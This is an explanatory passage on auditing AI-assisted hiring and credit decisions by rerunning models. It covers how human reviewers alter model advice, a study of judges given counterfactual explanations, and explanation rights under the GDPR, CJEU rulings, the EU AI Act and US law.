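Many organisations use a model only for advice and leave the decision to a person. An investigator can rerun the model, but not the person's response to its advice.

Suppose the model advises against Jones in 70% of runs and against Miller in 60%. The recruiter rejects 90% of the applicants the model advises against and 20% of those it favours. If she treats both men alike, her final rejection rates are:

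- Jones: 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 20% = 69%
- Miller: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 20% = 62%

Her involvement reduces the gap from 10 points to 7. But if she rejects Jones 40% of the time when the model's output favours him, his rejection rate rises to 75% and the gap widens to 13 points. Rerunning the model alone shows a 10-point gap in both cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that in such mixed decisions, good records at least show exactly where people overrode the algorithm. An auditor could use them to compare how often the recruiter overrides advice in favour of Black and white applicants. A difference would not prove bias, since the applicants also differ in other ways. The records also would not show why she overrode the advice in any one case or, when she followed it, whether she weighed it or simply accepted it.

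Adding a person does not guarantee a meaningful check on a model. Experiments suggest that people often accept a system's answers blindly or stubbornly disagree with them. Buijsman describes a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

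Replay results might help a person judge an AI's advice. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues tested a similar idea on eight sitting state judges in the United States, who averaged 16 years on the bench. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. It uses nine facts, such as age and earlier failures to appear in court, to score the risks that a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again, each from 1 to 6. A separate table turns the scores into a recommendation.

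The researchers gave the judges realistic invented cases based on records from Iowa. Each judge read the recommendation, thought aloud and made a decision. The judge then saw single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient, and could revise the decision.

The explanations did not change the judges' decisions as the researchers had hoped. At first, the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. One thought a man with two missed court dates now had only one. Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because they saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. The researchers gave the last four judges more training, including concrete ways to use the information, and got the same result. Only one judge could imagine using it, for example to question the formula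 if a small change in the facts changed the recommendation a lot.

The misreading is worrying in itself, because a judge who mistakes a hypothetical conviction for a real one could jail someone over it. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training explains the judges' reaction. Judges often ask whether an injury would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what they would decide about a defendant with a different past.

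The experiment had only eight judges, each given a few invented cases, which is too few to show how judges in general would react. It also tested explanations as an aid to making a decision, whereas Jones would use replay to challenge a decision already made. Since courts already ask this kind of question in discrimination cases, judges may find replay easier to use as evidence than as advice.

### What the law lets people demand

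The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what this means in the case of a customer it calls CK. A mobile operator had refused her a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

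In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Rerunning a model provides this kind of answer, and a bank that uses a language model could hardly give it reliably any other way. But the CJEU did not require a rerun or say that the applicant may choose which data to vary. A bank might therefore tell the applicant about the missed credit-card payment and never test the 14-month gap.

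The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The CJEU limited this tactic in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court treated the credit score itself as an automated decision because a bad score would inevitably lead to a refusal. The agency was also best placed to explain the score.

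Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers mixed decisions more directly. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, a person whom the decision significantly harms can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give them a right to know what the decision would have been with different data.

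It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them, including automatic logging. For hiring and credit systems, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not change the date of Article 86, so the right formally exists, but a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the definition applies.

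Even after that date, the Act will generally not cover high-risk systems that were already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The logging rules will not guarantee that a decision can be replayed faithfully, because a log of events need not contain the full prompt, the model version and the settings.

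The Omnibus gives regulators stronger powers than it gives applicants. The EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and to keep the data and documents it needs. These powers cover only systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly those where the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. A bank that builds its own loan system on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority. National bodies that enforce equality law can request documentation about a system through those authorities, but documents do not show what the model would have decided about a different applicant.

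American applicants have no general right of this kind. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the audits compare results for groups of applicants, so they need not rerun anyone's file. Lawsuits may offer more, because before a trial each side can ask for evidence the other holds, which could include access to the software for testing. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true.

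| Law | Who could seek a rerun | How |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A data protection authority or court | By checking the company's explanation; the applicant can ask only for the explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Nobody directly | The applicant can request an explanation, which the company may or may not base on reruns |
| AI Act, powers of the AI Office | The AI Office | By ordering access to a system it supervises |
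| Local Law 144 | Nobody on behalf of one applicant | The auditor could add reruns to the required group comparison |
| American discrimination law, as in the Workday case | The people suing | By requesting access as evidence, which a judge can grant or limit |

### Retired models, missing records and trade secrets

A right to a rerun is useless if the model is no longer available. Companies that offer hosted models withdraw old versions, and their customers have no copy of the weights. Jones's employer might therefore be unable to repeat the decision even with a perfect record of the prompt and settings. If the replacement model treats Jones and Miller alike, that does not show whether the model that rejected Jones did so too.

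Legal disputes can easily outlast a model. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce the ruling when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025.

An employer that runs a model with public weights can avoid the problem by keeping a copy. One that rents its model could negotiate access to each version for as long as rejected applicants can sue. It could also test a random sample of its decisions before a version disappears, though the sample might not include Jones's.

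Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that when evidence is missing, courts can assume it would have hurt the party that should have provided it, or hold that party liable for unreasonable record-keeping. Either response would give employers a reason to keep what a replay needs, but would be harder to justify against an employer whose supplier withdrew the model without the employer's agreement.

Keeping everything also reduces applicants' privacy, because their files contain personal information that they may want the employer to delete. Searching for proxies requires still more sensitive data, such as applicants' race. The European Union has widened the exception that lets companies process such data to detect and correct bias, but they may do so only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

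Trade secrecy is a weaker obstacle to replay than to most other kinds of explanation, since an investigator needs only the inputs and outputs. The employer's hidden instructions may still be confidential, and its supplier may refuse to let outsiders run the model thousands of times. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information when access would reveal a trade secret. Instead, the company has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. A court could handle a replay the same way, by appointing an expert to run the model in confidence and report only the decision rates. Jones would learn how much his name mattered without seeing the instructions or the weights, but he would have to trust that the employer had given the expert the model it had used to reject him.
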